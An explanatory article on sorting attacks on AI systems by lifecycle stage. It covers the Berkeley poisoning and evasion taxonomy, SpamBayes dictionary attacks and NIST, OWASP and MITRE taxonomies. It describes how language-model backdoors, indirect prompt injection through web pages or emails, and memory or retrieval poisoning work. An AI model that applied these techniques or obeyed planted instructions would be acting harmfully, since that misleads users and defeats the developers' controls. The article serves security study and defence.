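# Lifecycle stage as a way of classifying attacks on AI systems

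## What does it mean to sort attacks by lifecycle stage?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Researchers sort the attacks in several ways. One of the oldest is by lifecycle stage, meaning the phase of making or running an AI system at which the attack happens. For example, a spammer can attack a spam filter during training by getting junk messages into the "good" mail it learns from, or attack the finished filter by misspelling a few words so that it lets a message through. Between 2006 and 2010, researchers at Berkeley built a taxonomy around this division, and it works well for spam filters.

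Attacks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are harder to sort by lifecycle stage. Developers train these models in many phases, other companies adapt them and build products on them, and the finished models keep reading text from strangers. Two careful people can therefore assign the same attack to different stages and both be right.

### One model, from web text to agent

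*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released along with their data, code and partly trained versions. Most developers keep the details of how they make their models private.

Their main source was Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, in 104 snapshots running to the end of 2024. Filters for spam, adult content, repetition and text in languages other than English cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored the pages for quality, and the team repeated the best ones up to seven times. Web pages made up 76.1 per cent of the final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and most of the rest was academic PDFs, program code and mathematics. Three billion web pages are too many for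 people to read before training, so software chose them, largely for quality and topic. A well-written page by a hostile author would therefore have had about the same chance of being included as any other.

The team used this mix for pretraining, the first and largest training run. The model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's weights to make the right token a little more likely. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what the model outputs. Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

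Training continued on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, a phase that developers call midtraining. The model was then trained on long documents so that it could handle about 65,000 tokens at once. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training in general as a sequence of phases, in which each phase starts from the weights that the earlier ones left and the datasets usually get smaller and narrower. A later phase therefore inherits whatever an earlier one put into the weights, and may or may not overwrite it.

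The result so far is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training, meaning the training after pretraining, turns it into an assistant. (The Olmo team counts midtraining and the long-document phase as part of building the base model and keeps "post-training" for what follows.) The chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, went through three steps:

- Supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, in this case about 2.15 million prompts with good answers. Some 300,000 of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of conversations between members of the public and a chatbot.
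- Preference training, in which the team paired a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and trained the model to favour the better one.
- Reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers, a program or another model scored them, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely.

The institute then put the weights online. Anyone who downloads them can fine-tune them again and pass on the result, whereas companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their weights on their own servers and sell access.

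The model can then go into quite different products. In a plain chatbot, its input is the user's message, the earlier conversation and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the application's developer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application first fetches documents that match the question and adds them to the model's input. For example, a RAG financial assistant asked about a company's quarterly income looks up the company's announcements and answers from those.

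An agent also acts. The model requests a tool call, such as a web search, and ordinary software carries it out. The text or data that the tool sends back, called the tool return, is added to what the model reads before its next move. Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo 3 Instruct this way on short factual questions, with a Google search tool, a tool for opening web pages and a limit of ten turns. The larger version got 84.7 per cent right. They also tested the model without tools, so it had to answer from its "parametric knowledge", meaning what training had stored in the weights.

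### Weights, context and what lies between

Chatting with a model does not change its weights, and the same weights serve every user. If something bad gets into them, it stays there for every user until the developer trains it out or replaces the model. Starting again is slow and expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that making their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at rental prices.

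Context is all the text a language model has available when it produces an output: the system prompt, the conversation, any fetched documents and tool returns, and the answer so far. Anthropic's developer documentation, *context windows*, likens it to a "working memory", distinct from the text the model was trained on. The application usually discards the context when the task ends, so the next user starts without it. A model can learn a task or a pattern from its context with no change to its weights (researchers call this in-context learning), but it normally loses what it learned when the context is discarded.

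Some products, however, save notes between conversations. In an example from Anthropic's *parametric memory and context*, a lesson on how Claude remembers things, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes it down. On Thursday the note is added to a new conversation before the user's first message. The weights haven't changed, but the preference has carried over. A company's document archive does this on a larger scale, since one file can appear in the contexts of hundreds of employees. Stored text therefore falls between the weights and the temporary context. It outlasts the task and can reach many people, but an administrator can delete it in a minute once someone finds the problem.

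### The basic attacks

Poisoning means corrupting a system's training data so that the system later behaves as the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes one method. Some publishers of training datasets distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pages themselves. An attacker can buy a listed domain and replace its content, and every developer who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's version.

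A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the usual example, from image recognition, an attacker adds a small white square to some training pictures and gives them all the same false label. The trained model then classifies ordinary pictures correctly but gives the false label to any picture with the square. Attackers commonly install backdoors by poisoning the training data, though someone with access to the weights can also put one in directly.

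In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that an already trained model gets it wrong, without interfering with the training. For example, a few marks on a stop sign can cause a car's vision system to classify it as a speed limit sign.

Indirect prompt injection is a newer attack, specific to language models. Without interacting with the model directly, the attacker plants instructions in outside content that it will read, such as a web page or an email. For example, an attacker might hide text on a product page instructing any shopping assistant to recommend that product above its rivals. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this can work because a language model receives instructions and data together, as one run of text. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a visitor types text into a form and the database runs it as a command.

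The NIST glossary uses "poisoning" only for interference during training. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, also apply it to retrieval archives, tool descriptions and saved memories, and they warn that the term alone is not enough because what the attacker poisons varies. It helps to call this wider use inference-time poisoning, which means corrupting material that a finished model reads and learns from while in use. For example, if someone slips a document with false income figures into the financial assistant's archive, the assistant may repeat the figures to everyone who asks, even though the document contains no instructions.

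Experimenters usually measure all of these by attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack produces the behaviour the attacker wants.

### Stage as one axis among several

A classification axis is a single property used to divide attacks into groups. Lifecycle stage is one such axis. Other common axes are the attacker's goal (to make the system unavailable, cause errors, extract private information or get round restrictions), capability (control of training data, the weights, documents the model will read, or only a prompt box) and knowledge (from full details of the model to none). One can also group attacks by input channel, the route by which material reaches a system, such as a user's message, the public web or a tool return.

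Keeping these axes separate is useful because an attack's place on one seldom determines its place on the others. Vassilev and colleagues arrange their taxonomy of generative systems by goal first, and have to list some attacks more than once because the same technique can serve different goals. Natanzi and Tang record stage, objective, capability, mechanism and type of defence separately for the papers they survey. They do this because real attacks combine techniques. A single indirect prompt injection might arrive in a poisoned retrieval document, be disguised with unusual characters, leak the system prompt and then trigger a tool that has more privileges than it needs. Such an attack is hard to classify under one attack name, and not much easier to classify under one stage.

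### Entry, change and effect

"The stage of an attack" can refer to when the attacker acts, when the model's weights change, or when the model misbehaves. Suppose that in autumn 2024 an attacker publishes a few hundred web pages in which a rare phrase precedes compliance with a forbidden request. A crawler copies the pages, they pass a developer's filters, and in 2025 the developer pretrains a model on them, which changes its weights. The developer finishes post-training and releases the model, which refuses forbidden requests as other models do. In 2026 somebody includes the phrase in a forbidden request, and the model complies.

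The attacker's material enters the system during pretraining (the stage of entry) and changes the weights (the altered state). The harm appears during use (the stage of effect), perhaps a year or more later. Someone investigating the incident in 2026 sees only a strange prompt and a bad answer, so it looks just like an attack on a finished model.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage at which the attacker mounts them, which is usually the stage of entry. They observe that availability attacks may begin in training or deployment, but that people typically feel the impact in deployment. The same is true of backdoors. Sorting only by the stage at which the effect is felt would therefore achieve little, because most attacks would fall into the same group.

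Backdoors are hard to classify even by that rule, since the attacker may have to act twice. For predictive systems such as image classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time, because someone has to put the white square on the picture. With a language model, the attacker's work can be over once the poisoned pages are in the training data. If the trigger is a common word or a company's name, innocent users will type it themselves.

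The same three questions separate attacks that the plain division into training and use would lump together.

| Attack | Stage of entry | Altered state | Stage of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from planted web pages | Pretraining | Weights | Use, whenever the trigger appears |
| Marks on a stop sign | Use | Only the current input | Use, at once |
| Instruction hidden in an email | Use | Only the current context | Use, during the same task |
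| The same instruction, saved in an assistant's memory notes | Use | Stored text | Use, in later conversations |
| False figures in a company archive | Use | Stored text | Use, whenever a question brings up the document |

Four of the five attacks enter and take effect while the system is in use. The marks on the stop sign are harmless to a car on another road, but the false figures can go on misleading people for months because that attack leaves an altered state behind.

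### The attacker's own lifecycle

Security people also use "lifecycle" to describe the steps an intruder takes, from scouting the target to getting in to doing the damage. They call this sequence an attack lifecycle or a kill chain. Its stages are steps in the attacker's work, whereas the lifecycle stages used to classify attacks on AI are stages in making and running the system.

The attacker's steps need not correspond to stages in the system's lifecycle at all. Natanzi and Tang sketch an attacker who starts as an ordinary user sending prompts, then poisons a public web page, waits for the system to retrieve it, and uses the agent's resulting behaviour to gain further access. These are four successive steps on a kill chain, but if the system's timeline is divided only into training and use, they all fall under use, because the model finished training long before the first prompt. A single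 step can also reach two systems at different stages. For example, after an attacker plants a web page, a shopping agent might open it that afternoon and a crawler might copy it that night for somebody's next pretraining run.

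## Where did the split between training-time and deployment-time attacks come from?

The division of a learning system's timeline into training and use goes back to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, a 2006 paper by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. Their example was a network intrusion detector, a program that learns to tell normal traffic from break-ins. They called an attack causative if the attacker alters the training process by influencing the training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves training alone and looks for mistakes that the trained system already makes, for example by sending it test traffic and watching what it blocks.

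The attacks were older than the split. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a spammer could fool simple filters by changing a few words without making the message much harder to read. Theorists had studied corrupted training examples since the 1980s. The Berkeley group put both lines of work into one scheme.

Influence is one of three axes in that scheme. The security violation axis separates integrity attacks, which get harmful items past the system, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes useless. The specificity axis runs from targeted attacks on a single item to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of items. Combining the two ends of each axis gives eight kinds of attack.

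*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) applied the scheme to spam filters. In its example of a causative integrity attack, a spammer who wants to send the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends a harmless email that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that checks only which words occur cannot tell the two apart, so if it trains on the harmless email as good mail, it may let the advertisement through. In an exploratory integrity attack, the spammer misspells the suspicious words or replaces them with synonyms, without changing the filter.

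### The two games

The 2010 paper also describes each kind of attack as a game between a defender and an attacker. The exploratory game goes as follows:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, *H*.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure for producing evaluation data, meaning the messages that the trained filter will have to judge.
3. The defender collects training data *X*, which the attacker has not touched, and trains a filter, *f* = *H*(*X*).
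4. The attacker's procedure produces the evaluation data *E*, using whatever the attacker knows about *X* and *f*.
5. The filter classifies every message in *E*, and each side adds up its costs.

In the causative game, the attacker chooses two procedures at step 2, one for the evaluation data and one for the training data. At step 3, the defender therefore trains on data the attacker has influenced. The other steps are the same.

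The influence axis determines the order of moves. In the exploratory game, training produces the filter *f* before the attacker supplies any material, so the attacker can only react to it. In the causative game, the attacker first supplies material that helps determine *f*, then gets another move against the resulting filter.

The other two axes determine which errors help the attacker and hurt the defender. A spammer gains when spam gets through, so in an integrity attack the defender loses by missing spam. A merchant who wants a competitor's email orders to disappear gains when legitimate mail is blocked. The losses are concentrated on a few messages in a targeted attack and spread over many in an indiscriminate one. Both the spammer and the merchant could attack either during training or after deployment.

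Barreno and colleagues define the influence axis by what the attacker can do, and a causative attacker, who can influence training, may still act after it ends. The image backdoor described earlier, for example, requires the attacker to act both during training and afterward.

### Searching for an input and searching for training data

Later researchers wrote the same contrast as two optimisation problems. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of machine learning security, describe evasion as a search for a small change to an input. If a trained classifier *f* gives a picture *x* the right label, the attacker looks for a change *r* that makes it give the wrong label *l*:

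minimise the size of *r*, subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*

The model stays fixed during the attack, so an attacker who has the weights can calculate how its output responds to each pixel. One method shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount, in whichever direction raises the model's error. It caused an otherwise accurate handwritten-digit classifier to misclassify 89.4 per cent of the altered images.

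Poisoning requires a search through a training run. *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning* (2024) gives the usual formula for an attacker who wants to do as much general damage as possible. Write *D* for the clean training data, *p* for the poison, *V* for a separate set of test examples and *L* for the loss, a measure of error. The attacker's problem is then:

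choose *p* to maximise *L*(*w*(*p*), *V*), where *w*(*p*) are the weights that minimise *L* on *D* and *p* together

Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation, the defender's training, sits inside another, the attacker's search. The poison affects the error on *V* only through the weights that training produces, so in principle the attacker has to train a whole model to test each candidate.

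Attackers therefore take shortcuts, which *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reviews. For some simple models, they can solve the inner problem exactly. For neural networks, they can run a few training steps and work backwards through them to calculate how changing the poison would have changed the result. Another method picks poison that pushes the weights in the same direction as the attacker's own goal would, so that ordinary training moves the model toward that goal. Poisoning remains a standard test problem for new bilevel solvers. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) uses a version with a regression model and 100 training points.

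### How much corruption defeats any learner?

Learning theory offers a limit that holds whatever algorithm the defender chooses. In 1993 Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered a learner that must, with high probability, find a rule with an error rate below ε. Each training example is genuine with probability 1 − β. With probability β, the attacker supplies any example at all, with full knowledge of the right answers and of the learner's internal state. Under very weak conditions on the set of possible rules, no learner can succeed if

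β ≥ ε/(1 + ε)

For 90 per cent accuracy, ε is 0.1 and the limit is 0.1/1.1, or one example in eleven (about 9.1 per cent).

The proof constructs two situations that produce identical training data. In a spam example, nine tenths of spam is obviously spam, nine tenths of good mail is obviously good, and the rest of the mail consists of job offers and prize notices. In the first situation, the job offers are spam and the prize notices are good. In the second, the reverse is true.

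In both situations, eleven training emails labelled as spam typically contain nine obvious ones, one job offer and one prize notice. The attacker planted the prize notice in the first situation and the job offer in the second, and does the same to the good mail. The learner can therefore only guess which situation it is in, and a wrong guess misclassifies a tenth of the spam and a tenth of the good mail. Collecting more email does not help, because the proportions stay the same.

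This limit applies even to the best possible learner, and an actual filter may fail with much less corrupted data. Kearns and Li also show that, given enough data, a learner can succeed when β is below ε/4 (2.5 per cent in this example) by finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples, but finding that rule can take an impractical amount of computing. Theorists still use this model of an attacker. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares it with a stronger one, in which the attacker can choose which examples to corrupt.

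### The attack on SpamBayes

The Berkeley group tested causative attacks on SpamBayes, a spam filter downloaded more than 700,000 times. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues published the first results in 2008 in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, and the main case study in the 2010 paper extends them.

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. It divides the share of spam containing the word by the sum of that share and the share of good mail containing it, then applies a correction for rare words. The filter combines the scores of a message's most telling words to label the message spam, ham (good mail) or unsure.

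In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails containing a huge list of ordinary words. The victim correctly labels them as spam and trains the filter on them, which raises the spam score of every word on the list. In an inbox with 5,000 spam and 5,000 good emails, a word that appears in ten good emails and no spam has a score of 0. After 100 attack emails, its score is about 0.91. A common word that appears in 2,000 good emails and 500 spam emails only moves from 0.20 to 0.23.

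Rare words are therefore the weak point. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which predates the NIST report of the same name, explains that the next email will probably contain several rare words, even though any particular one is unlikely to appear.

Nelson and colleagues point out that SpamBayes scores each word separately, and that raising a word's score never makes a message look less like spam. The best attack email therefore contains every possible word, so the attacker does not have to solve a difficult bilevel optimization problem to find it.

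The researchers used a public collection of 92,189 emails for the experiments, based on the archive of the energy company Enron. The 2010 paper reports tests on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, in which attack emails made up 1 per cent of the training data, or about ten emails. One version of the attack used a spelling dictionary, another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, and a third simulated an email containing every possible word. The table shows how the filter classified good mail.

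| Attack | Ham | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Spelling dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because real email is full of slang and misspellings. In the larger, 10,000-message inboxes of the 2008 experiments, 101 emails of Usenet words made the filter misclassify 36 per cent of good mail. Those emails were only about 1 per cent of the messages, but each was enormous. By the time attack emails made up 2 per cent of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

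A focused attack aims at one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of its words and sends spam containing them. When attack emails made up 1 per cent of the training data, guessing 30 per cent of the target's words reduced its chance of being classified as "ham" (legitimate) to 30 per cent. Guessing half the words reduced it to 5.8 per cent, and guessing 90 per cent reduced it to zero.

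Barreno and colleagues also tried a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains one filter with a new email and another without it, compares their accuracy on a set of test messages, and discards the email if it noticeably reduces accuracy. The defence caught every dictionary email, and the filter again recognised 95 per cent of good mail. It was much weaker against focused attacks, removing only 25 per cent of the attack emails even when the attacker had guessed every word, probably because a focused attack harms one future message, which may not resemble anything in the test set. Both attacks enter at the same stage and corrupt the same word scores, so in this case the specificity axis is a better guide than the influence axis to whether the defence will work.

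### From influence to pipeline

In 2011 Huang and colleagues redrew the games as a diagram in which training leads to evaluation and the attacker can attack both stages. They also added privacy as a third kind of security violation, in which the attacker uses the system's responses to learn about its training data.

Papernot and colleagues organised attacks by the stage of a system's lifecycle. They describe a "machine learning pipeline" and cover the attacks on each phase in turn, from training to inference, when the finished model produces outputs. In their description, the weights are fixed during inference, and an attacker can neither poison the training data nor tamper with the model. The Berkeley axis had classified attacks by what the attacker could influence, while the pipeline classifies them by when they happen. The two classifications agree as long as all the influence on a model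 comes before its use.

Biggio and Roli report that people now mostly call causative attacks "poisoning" and exploratory attacks "evasion". "Exploratory" and "evasion" don't mean exactly the same thing, because an exploratory attacker may only want information, for example to copy a model by sending it many queries. By 2022, timing had become part of the definition of poisoning, which *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues) describes as an attack that happens at training time and degrades the model at test time.

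### Systems that keep learning

The researchers who drew this line knew that many systems keep learning after they are deployed. Nelson and colleagues assume that an organisation retrains SpamBayes periodically, perhaps every week, on the email its staff have received. An attacker therefore only has to send email to the filter while it is running. That email changes the word scores at the next retraining and does its harm once the retrained filter is in use. This is a classic training-time attack, but it counts as a deployment-time attack if attacks are classified by when the malicious material enters the system.

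The 2006 paper had already warned that continuous training may make causative attacks easier, and that gradual ones may be hard to detect. It includes a mathematical model of a gradual attack. A detector accepts traffic as normal if it lies within a fixed distance of the average of its training data, then retrains on everything it has accepted. An attacker who wants it to accept a particular break-in keeps sending traffic at the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest the break-in, which moves the average toward the break-in.

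If the detector starts with *N* genuine data points and all later traffic comes from the attacker, moving the average by *d* radii takes at least *N*(e<sup>*d*</sup> − 1) attack points. With 1,000 genuine points, moving it one radius takes about 1,718 attack points, and moving it three takes about 19,086. Keeping all the old data makes the average harder to move, but Huang and colleagues note that it also makes the detector slower to adapt to genuine changes in traffic.

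Huang and colleagues describe a similar attack on a detector for floods of hostile traffic, which retrained every week on the previous week's data. In this attack, which they called "Boiling Frog" poisoning, the attacker added increasing amounts of junk traffic each week along the route to be flooded later. When the junk grew by 5 or 15 per cent a week, the detector missed far more floods within a few weeks. Slower growth took many weeks to have this effect but was harder to notice. The detector removed all the traffic it flagged as suspicious before retraining, but what it flagged depended on data from the week before, which the attacker had already influenced.

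The formal games in the 2010 paper allow a classifier to alternate between training and evaluation, retraining on old and new data. They also allow the attacker and defender to play repeatedly, with full knowledge of earlier rounds. In one such game, the defender combines the predictions of several classifiers and adjusts their weights after every round. In some versions, the defender's average loss approaches that of the best single classifier, even though nobody knows in advance which one that will be.

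Even the 2022 definition must be read broadly to cover such systems. Cinà and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real case of poisoning, and Tay picked up offensive statements from members of the public who were talking to it. In this literature, "training time" therefore means any time new data changes the model, including long after release. In the filters and detectors that the Berkeley group studied, new data could change the system's behaviour only by changing *f*, but a language model can also learn from its context while *f* stays the same.

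## What stages do current taxonomies recognise?

Nearly all recent taxonomies of attacks on language models separate training a model from using it, but they have little else in common. The lists of stages published in 2025 and 2026 range from two to eight entries. Some entries are periods of time, and others are parts of a product, such as its document archive.

### NIST's two stages

The NIST taxonomy of March 2025 lists the fewest stages. Vassilev and colleagues divide a generative system's life into training, which usually consists of pretraining and fine-tuning, and deployment. They use the same two stages for predictive systems such as image classifiers.

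They trace many deployment-stage attacks to four common practices in applications built on text models:

- In-context instructions. The application joins the user's text to the system prompt, so a user can write text that overrides the developer's instructions or gets the model to reveal them.
- Run-time data ingestion. The application reads outside documents or web pages while it is running, which makes indirect prompt injection possible.
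- Output handling. The application uses the model's output to fill in part of a web page, or to build a command that runs without anyone checking it.
- Agents. These combine the previous two practices in a loop.

These practices are design choices rather than periods of time. An agent that reads a web page and then runs a command ingests data and handles output within seconds, so a reader who knows only that an attack happened "at deployment" can't tell much about how the attacker got in.

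Vassilev and colleagues divide the lifecycle more finely when they discuss defences. They number the phases of a model's life, including data collection, pretraining, post-training, evaluation and broad public release, and use them to classify defences against users who attack a model through its prompt. Although these attacks happen at deployment, much of the defence comes earlier. Safety training belongs to pretraining and post-training, and bug bounties (rewards for people who report weaknesses) belong to evaluation.

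Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of a newer edition on 9 November 2026, and the public can comment until 18 December. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes a focus on agents and a new index of attacks on them. The taxonomy still classifies attacks by lifecycle stage, among other properties. The March 2025 edition remains the latest final version.

### Finer divisions

Natanzi and Tang use eight stages: data collection, pretraining, post-training alignment, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting and inference, tool and agent execution, and deployment and maintenance. They describe each stage as both a step in time and a security boundary, a point at which a system has to decide what to trust.

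The order is only partly chronological. Deployment comes last, although a company has to deploy a chatbot before customers can prompt it. Retrieval, prompting and tool execution can all happen while an assistant answers one question. The early stages also overlap. Malicious documents are listed under data collection and backdoor triggers under pretraining, so an attack that plants a backdoor through web pages would belong to both.

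The longer list helps separate attacks that share a name. Natanzi and Tang recommend scanning training data for poison, checking signatures on downloaded model files, and restricting which sources a retrieval system can use. All three defend against poisoning, but a security team would apply them in different places.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) uses a much shorter list of stages, suited to proving theorems. It treats an AI system as two algorithms, LEARN and INFER. LEARN turns data into a model and covers pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. INFER takes the model, a prompt and possibly further context, and produces a result. The paper then defines security as a game, as cryptographers do, and specifies what the attacker may do in it. An attacker might insert material into LEARN or INFER, and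 might also be able to see the weights.

Their taxonomy classifies attacks by phase and by "attack vector", the attacker's entry point. The phases are learning, which is divided into pretraining and fine-tuning, and inference. In practice, phase and attack vector nearly coincide. By definition, a data-based attack changes training or fine-tuning data, so it always belongs to the learning phase. A prompt-based attack changes the data sent to the model for inference, so it always belongs to the inference phase. A more detailed list of entry points, with separate entries for emails, archives and tool returns, would add information that the phase does not give.

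Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, look closely at one part of training and divide it into three phases:

- Before tuning, a developer chooses a base model, which may already contain a backdoor.
- During tuning, an attacker may poison the examples or misuse a service that lets customers upload their own training data.
- After tuning, people merge, share and deploy the results, and an attacker may tamper with them or publish malicious ones.

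They leave out attacks that work only through prompts or retrieved documents, because those attacks do not update the model's weights. They also keep timing separate from the state of the model. For example, a method they place after tuning can apply either to a base model or to one that already refuses harmful requests.

*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) covers agents that test an organisation's security by trying to break into its systems with permission. It uses three lifecycle categories (pretraining, fine-tuning and inference) and three architectural ones (memory and retrieval, messages between agents, and tools). T Y and Nath separate the two groups because any product built on a language model inherits the lifecycle weaknesses, while the architectural ones arise only if the product has the relevant part. One agent they review, ARACNE, uses a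 single model to type commands into a terminal. It has no lasting memory, retrieval or other agents, so tools are the only architectural category that applies. AutoPentester has a supervisor, several worker agents and a retrieval system, and is exposed to all three architectural categories.

T Y and Nath call the two groups perpendicular axes, but each of their categories belongs to only one group. An attack that corrupts an agent's memory happens at a particular time, usually while the agent is in use, so on a true grid it would have a position on both axes.

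### Lists for security teams

The *AI Exchange*, an online guide from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, has separate chapters for attacks through a model's input, attacks on the development environment and supply chain, and other attacks on a running system. *2. Input threats* includes evasion, prompt injection and forged messages between agents. *4. Runtime conventional security threats* covers attacks that any IT system faces, such as a break-in to an application's user database. The guide separates development attacks from the other two groups by when they happen, and separates those two groups by the attacker's route.

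An earlier edition of the OWASP guide listed three ways to poison a model during development: through the data, the development environment and the supply chain. It put "runtime model poisoning" in a different chapter. The same change to the same weights would therefore fall in different chapters depending on whether the attacker made it during development or at runtime.

OWASP also publishes ranked lists of risks, which do not use stages. Its 2025 top ten for language model applications has separate entries for prompt injection, supply chain, data and model poisoning, and weaknesses in the databases that retrieval systems search. Its top ten for agents, published in December 2025, includes memory and context poisoning, and insecure communication between agents.

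MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS sorts these techniques into columns by the attacker's tactical aim, from reconnaissance and initial access to exfiltration (getting stolen data out) and impact. The columns follow the kill chain described earlier, so a column does not identify a stage in the system's life. For example, training-data poisoning appears under resource development, because the attacker may be preparing for a later attack, and under persistence, because the poison can give the attacker a lasting foothold.

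| List | Main entries | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues, March 2025 | Training (pretraining and fine-tuning); deployment | Time |
| Natanzi and Tang | Data collection; pretraining; post-training; packaging and supply chain; retrieval and memory; prompting; tools and agents; deployment and maintenance | Time in the early entries, mostly components in the later ones |
| Villa and colleagues | Learning (pretraining and fine-tuning); inference | Which algorithm is running |
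| Li and colleagues | Before, during and after fine-tuning | Time, relative to one round of fine-tuning |
| T Y and Nath | Pretraining; fine-tuning; inference; memory and retrieval; messages between agents; tools | Time for the first three, components for the rest |
| OWASP, AI Exchange | Input; development; other attacks on a running system | Time and the attacker's route |
| OWASP, top ten lists | Ranked risks | Kind of weakness |
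| MITRE ATLAS | Reconnaissance, initial access, persistence, exfiltration, impact and others | The attacker's aim |

### Is the supply chain a stage?

Developers often customise a model with an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without altering the original weights. An attacker could train an adapter with a backdoor and upload it to a sharing site, where a company might download it and attach it to its chatbot.

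Natanzi and Tang would classify this attack under packaging and supply chain. Li and colleagues would place it after tuning, because the adapter is already finished when the company gets it. They would place the attack before tuning if the attacker had instead published a complete model with a backdoor and the company had fine-tuned that model. OWASP's guide treats supply-chain attacks as part of development.

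In the NIST taxonomy, the adapter counts as model poisoning, which is a training-stage attack. It is also a supply-chain attack, which Vassilev and colleagues list as a separate class alongside availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. The other four classes are goals an attacker might have, but "supply chain" describes how the attacker gets in, so an attack can belong to that class and to one of the others.

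The period after one organisation finishes a model and before another runs it is worth recognising as a stage, because somebody can tamper with the files then, and cryptographic signatures can reveal the change. But "supply chain" is too broad a name for it. Vassilev and colleagues also use the term for poisoned data that developers collect from the web, long before the weights are finished. At the other end of the lifecycle, OWASP's list for agents uses it for tools that an agent loads while running. "Distribution" would be a clearer name for the stage, and "supply chain" could then mean dependence on other people's work, which exists at every stage.

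### Retrieval, memory and maintenance

Taxonomies disagree about retrieval and memory partly because their lists serve different purposes. Natanzi and Tang make them a stage, T Y and Nath treat them as components, and NIST covers retrieval under run-time ingestion. A component list suits someone reviewing a product's design, who can skip the archive if the product doesn't have one. It is less useful to someone reconstructing an incident, because the label "retrieval" doesn't indicate when the attack took place. An attacker might have planted a document before the product launched or an hour before it misled a customer.

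Only Natanzi and Tang name maintenance as a stage. Their description of it includes insecure updates, exposed network connections, weak monitoring and the lack of any way to roll back a change. An insecure update can let an attacker in, but weak monitoring usually matters afterwards, because it lets the damage continue. The stage therefore mixes ways into a system with failures to respond, and only the ways in belong in a list of when attacks happen.

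Villa and colleagues don't need such a stage, because an update to the weights would be another run of LEARN. NIST's numbered map does include monitoring and continued evaluation after release, but as points where defences can be applied.

### A time, a component or somebody's job

"Stage" has at least three meanings in these lists. It can mean a period, such as pretraining, or a component, such as a document archive, which may exist for years and is open to attack throughout. It can also mean the part of the work that a particular organisation is responsible for.

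The last meaning comes from how companies now build AI products. Vassilev and colleagues note that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and develop the application, and that this is more common with generative AI than with predictive AI. Each organisation has its own timeline. A laboratory that publishes a model's weights has finished training, but a hospital that downloads them to fine-tune a medical assistant has only just started. In Li and colleagues' three phases, a backdoor that someone adds to the published file comes after the laboratory's tuning and before the hospital's, so either description is correct if it specifies whose tuning it means.

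One team may also be responsible for activities that a timeline places in different stages. Vassilev and colleagues describe how a business adopts a language model: it defines the problem, selects a model, adapts it and integrates it into an application. Adapting the model includes both fine-tuning and prompt engineering, which means working out good instructions for the model. A team may do both in the same week, but NIST classifies poisoning the fine-tuning examples as a training-stage attack and attacking the system prompt as a deployment-stage attack.

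### The wording of European law

The European Union's AI Act names several of these attacks without grouping them by stage. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the safeguards must address attacks on "the training data set (data poisoning)" and on "pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)", as well as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" (adversarial examples or model evasion), confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

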